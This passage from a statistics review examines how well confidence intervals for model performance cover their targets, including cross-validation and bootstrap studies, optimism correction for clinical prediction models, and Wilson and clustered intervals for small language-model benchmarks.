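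The other two tasks have strongly correlated features, which make linear regression unstable. On the task about video conversion times, coverage was poor in small samples but improved with more data. On the task that uses protein properties, coverage was poor only for the linear models, and for ridge regression it worsened as the sample grew.

Changing the loss improved coverage more than changing the method. Capping the largest squared errors improved it considerably on these tasks. Among classification losses, coverage was worst for log-loss, the only one without an upper limit. However, capping the loss also changes the quantity being estimated. Even an interval with good coverage for the capped loss does not measure rare, very large errors, which may be what matters in practice.

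In a second stage, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested the three best methods on boosted trees and neural networks, using 50 search steps to tune the settings for each training set. All three methods tended to do worse when the fitting procedure was more random. Nested cross-validation with three repetitions did especially badly for neural networks, where almost all its standard errors came from the built-in limits on the interval's width instead of the estimated mean squared error. The neural networks were tested only with 5,000 cases, so this stage offers little guidance for smaller samples.

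### Two thousand real data sets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured coverage on about 1,800 real classification data sets, using one sample from each. For each, Roth withheld half of the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and computed a 95% interval for the AUC. Coverage was the share of data sets whose interval contained the AUC measured on the withheld rows.

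The naive interval uses the standard deviation of the five fold scores, divided by √5 and multiplied by 1.96. It contained the true value 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the t multiplier for five scores, raised coverage to 70%. A second experiment compared further methods on 1,761 data sets, with three repetitions of cross-validation.

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
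|---|---|---|
| Naive, with 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Naive, with the t multiplier | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Corrected for overlapping training sets | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation rerun on 500 bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| 1.96 fold standard deviations, without dividing by √5 | 87.4% | 86.5% |

These figures understate coverage of the true AUC because the withheld rows give only an estimate of it. That estimate uses as many cases as the cross-validation estimate, so it has about as much sampling error. If the two errors are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either error, and an interval that covers the true AUC 95% of the time would contain the estimate from the withheld rows only 83% of the time.

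This allows a rough correction. For normal errors, the 55% and 70% figures both imply that the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation about 2.3 times the naive standard error. Removing the reference estimate's contribution reduces this factor to about 1.65. By this calculation, the naive interval would contain the true AUC about 70% of the time and the t version about 83%. The widest rule would come close to 95%, so it may be much better calibrated than the measured 87% suggests.

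Roth attributes the remaining shortfall to the overlap between training sets, but coverage was 57% for data sets with fewer than 200 rows and 56% for those with at least 5,000. It was also nearly the same for logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Training uncertainty should matter much less for logistic regression on thousands of rows, where the naive interval should contain the noisy reference about 76% of the time if the model is roughly right. Some cause common to all sizes and algorithms must therefore contribute to the shortfall, but the experiment does not identify it.

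Roth recommends the widest rule, "Conservative-Z", which is unrelated to the conservative method that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested. With five folds, it makes the naive interval √5, or 2.24, times as wide. With ten folds it would make it 3.16 times as wide, although using more folds does not make the estimate less accurate, so the rule has no general justification beyond five folds. It gives approximately the greatest width that nested cross-validation allows, whether or not an interval that wide is necessary.

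The result for the corrected interval also looks too low. With one round of five folds and the proper t multiplier, this interval extends 1.86 fold standard deviations on each side, almost as far as the widest rule, so it should have had similar coverage. With a multiplier of 1.96, it would extend only 1.31, which fits the measured 76% coverage much better. Roth also lists two versions of the method that supposedly use different multipliers, but their coverage was identical for both algorithms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the method that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend.

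### Why the bootstrap failed for decision trees

Roth blames the 22.4% coverage on the instability of decision trees. But unstable models should make the results vary more between bootstrap samples, which would widen the interval. Repeated cases, which can leak between the training and test folds, are a better explanation.

With five folds, a test case in a bootstrap sample has a copy in the training folds about 55% of the time, and an unpruned tree predicts all of these cases correctly. If the tree gets 75% of new cases right, it will seem to get about 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.75 = 89% right. With 500 cases, this 14-point error is about seven times the standard error of the accuracy, so the whole interval usually lies above the true accuracy. Intervals could still contain the true accuracy on easy data sets, where accuracy is near 100%, and on very small ones, where the intervals are wide.

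Another of Roth's experiments supports this explanation. Roth added copies of test rows to the training data and measured the rise in AUC, divided by its standard deviation across data sets. With 10% duplication, the average rise was 1.11 for decision trees and 0.44 for logistic regression. With 30%, it was 1.38 and 0.48. Logistic regression has too few coefficients to memorise individual cases, which fits its much higher bootstrap coverage.

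Roth did not test whether duplicates caused the bootstrap failure, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, nearly all the failed intervals should lie above the reference AUC, and keeping every copy of a case in the same fold should restore most of the lost coverage. The weighted bootstrap of cross-validation, described in the previous section, prevents such leaks.

### The fitted model and the fitting procedure

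In the benchmark of 13 methods, choosing the risk or the expected risk as the target made little difference. In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) found a case where the choice of target is decisive.

They studied clinical prediction models, which researchers often evaluate on the patients used to develop them. The model's performance on those patients is its apparent performance, A. For each bootstrap sample, the researcher refits the model and measures its performance on the bootstrap sample (A*) and on the original patients (P*). The average of A* − P* estimates the optimism, and subtracting it from A gives the corrected estimate C.

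The location-shifted bootstrap builds its interval from the quantiles of

C + A* − A.

This reflects variation in both the training and the test data, so it suits the expected performance of the fitting procedure. For the performance of the one fitted model, Takano and colleagues instead use the quantiles of

A − (A* − P*).

Here P* stands in for the refitted model's true performance, so A* − P* imitates the error in evaluating a particular model. This method is called the optimism error bootstrap. A more accurate version, the nested error bootstrap, repeats the optimism correction inside every bootstrap sample, which raises the number of fits from 1,000 to more than 100,000 with the paper's settings.

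The choice matters most for calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual probabilities. Researchers measure it by regressing the outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. The slope should be 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. But when ordinary logistic regression is fitted by maximum likelihood, the slope on the training data is always exactly 1, so A and A* are always equal and the location-shifted interval has zero width. The two-stage bootstrap interval has a little width because the optimism correction varies slightly, but that width shrinks much faster than the real error.

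Takano and colleagues illustrated this with data from 2,188 heart-attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. For a model with 17 predictors, the corrected slope was 0.90. The two-stage interval of 0.88 to 0.92 seems to establish that the model's predictions are too extreme. The nested error interval was 0.76 to 1.05, so the data are also compatible with a perfect slope of 1.

Their simulations covered 70 scenarios, with 1,000 samples in each, and used 200,000 further cases to measure the fitted model's true performance. The samples had from one to 40 events per predictor, an event being the less common outcome, such as a death. The table summarises coverage of the fitted model's calibration slope.

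| Method | Coverage at a nominal 95% |
|---|---|
| Nested error bootstrap | 93% to 96% with 40 events per predictor |
| Optimism error bootstrap | 90% to 95% with 40 events per predictor |
| Two-stage bootstrap | About 15% to 20% with 40 events per predictor |
| Location-shifted bootstrap | Near zero from 3 events per predictor upwards |

The first two rows give the range of coverage over the calibration slope and intercept in the seven synthetic settings. The two-stage bootstrap became worse with more data because its intervals narrowed faster than the slopes of fitted models converged to 1. The simulations measured coverage only for the fitted model, so they do not show that the bootstrap fails for the average slope of the procedure, which varies far less around its estimate.

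For the AUC, the Brier score and log-loss, the four methods had similar coverage once there were many events per predictor. In theory, this should happen when the logistic model is correct, because small errors in its coefficients have no first-order effect on any of the three measures. The result is consistent with the similar coverage of risk and expected risk in the larger benchmark. It also helps explain why the two-stage and location-shifted bootstraps can work for a well-fitted logistic regression but fail in a benchmark that includes trees and forests.

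In small samples, the faster version of the new methods undercovered the AUC because its intervals were too narrow. They were 77% as wide as the nested version's with one event per predictor, 84% with five and 97% with 40. With one event per predictor, model fitting also failed so often that in the worst scenario only about 80% of samples produced an interval. The theory applies to unpenalised logistic regression with a fixed set of predictors, and Takano and colleagues leave penalties, tuning and variable selection to later work.

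### How much repeated splitting helps

Besides improving the intervals, evaluators can reduce the noise itself by using more splits. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured this reduction as a "sample gain", the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to match the precision of K random splits.

Nadeau and Bengio's approximation suggests that this gain soon levels off. If a share t of the cases is used for testing, the variance with K splits is t + (1 − t)/K times the variance with one split. With a test share of 20%, this implies a gain of a factor of 2.8 after five splits, 4.2 after 20 and never more than 5. The limit seems natural, since the full data set is only five times as large as the test set.

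In simulations by Eve and colleagues, the gain after 200 splits was about 5 for ridge regression and 15 for random features, a method that fits a linear model to randomly transformed inputs. In experiments on real data, including tissue images and language model fine-tuning, the gain was as high as 11 after only 20 splits. A gain above 5 is possible because part of the test error depends on the particular model. An unstable algorithm makes different mistakes on the same case after each training run, and averaging over many models cancels some of them. Ridge regression produces nearly the same model each time, so most of its gain comes from testing more of the cases.

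The older approximation works well for another stable algorithm. In the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, logistic regression on 1,000 cases of Higgs data had a mean squared error of 0.00237 around the expected risk with a single 90/10 split and 0.00033 with 25 splits. The ratio is 7.2, and the approximation gives 7.4. The margin of a 95% interval falls from about 9.5 percentage points to 3.6.

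The sample gain does not directly measure how precisely the expected risk is estimated. Eve and colleagues aim to estimate the expected risk, but they calculate the gain after subtracting each trained model's own risk from its score, which removes the variation in risk between training samples. A gain of 11 therefore means that the estimate is much closer to the average risk of the models trained on those splits. An interval for the expected risk may need to be wider than the gain suggests.

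Analysts need an interval that accounts for the data the splits share, however many splits they make. Nadeau and Bengio's correction may be too cautious for unstable algorithms, since it assumes that the gain from more splits cannot exceed 5 when 20% of the data is used for testing.

### Fixed models and short tests

The problem is simpler when nobody retrains the model, as when a user tests a finished language model on a benchmark, because there is no training uncertainty. The target is the model's risk, and the questions are a sample from a larger population of possible questions. This sample is often small. Eve and colleagues list ACI-Bench, a medical benchmark with 207 examples, and MBPP, a programming benchmark with 974. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 5.4 percentage points with 207 questions and 2.5 with 974.

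These margins come from the textbook interval, which estimates the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of correct answers. Like the bootstrap, this formula works poorly when accuracy is near 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value p instead of from p̂. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model answers all 15 questions correctly, the textbook interval is the single point 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%. The table gives the exact coverage of both intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution.

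| True accuracy | Questions | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 95% | 96% |
| 95% | 30 | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 50 | 92% | 96% |
| 95% | 100 | 88% | 97% |
| 99% | 100 | 63% | 92% |

The textbook formula's coverage depends mostly on how many mistakes the model is likely to make. At 80% accuracy, 30 questions are plenty, but at 99% accuracy even 100 are far too few. Coverage does not rise steadily with the number of questions, because the number of mistakes must be a whole number. The Wilson formula applies only to proportions, so scores such as F1 still need a corrected bootstrap like Anglin's.

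### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the analyst should calculate the difference on each question and build an interval for the average difference. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time and their results have a correlation of 0.5. With 974 questions, the margin for the difference is 2.5 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as independent would widen the margin to 3.6 points, and the analyst might miss a real improvement.

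The paired interval depends only on the questions where the models disagree, so it can fail even when both models make many mistakes. If they disagree on 4% of all possible questions, about 29% of 30-question tests will contain no disagreement, and every bootstrap difference will be zero. This helps explain why Arawjo found that no method reached nominal coverage for paired pass-or-fail results. Computing a separate Wilson interval for each model does not solve the problem, because it ignores the pairing.

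### Related questions and repeated answers

Benchmark questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. This grouping raises the variance in the same way as having several texts from one person. If a benchmark has 100 passages with five questions each, and 30% of the variance in the results is between passages, a 95% interval that ignores the grouping covers the true value about 81% of the time.

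To account for the groups, the analyst can add up the deviations from the average score within each passage before squaring them. For n questions, the standard error is

(1/n)√(D₁² + … + D_G²),

where D_g is the sum of the deviations for passage g and G is the number of passages. Mistakes that occur together then increase the standard error, as they should.

This fix requires enough groups, however many questions each contains. When Anglin resampled whole people, coverage fell short of 95%, largely because percentile intervals are too narrow for a sample of only 20 people. More texts from the same people would not help much. If a tenth of the variance lies between people, 20 people can never provide more information than 200 independent texts.

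Repeated answers to the same question are another kind of group. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an analyst may ask each question several times. If she collects ten answers to each of 100 questions and half of the variance lies between questions, an interval that treats the 1,000 answers as independent has about 60% coverage. She should average the ten answers to each question and build the interval from the 100 averages.

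The questions here correspond to the input data in a simulation, and the repeated answers correspond to the runs. Asking the same questions again reduces only the run-to-run noise. Even unlimited answers to each question would reduce the variance of this analyst's score by only about 9% compared with ten answers each, and reducing it much further would require new questions.
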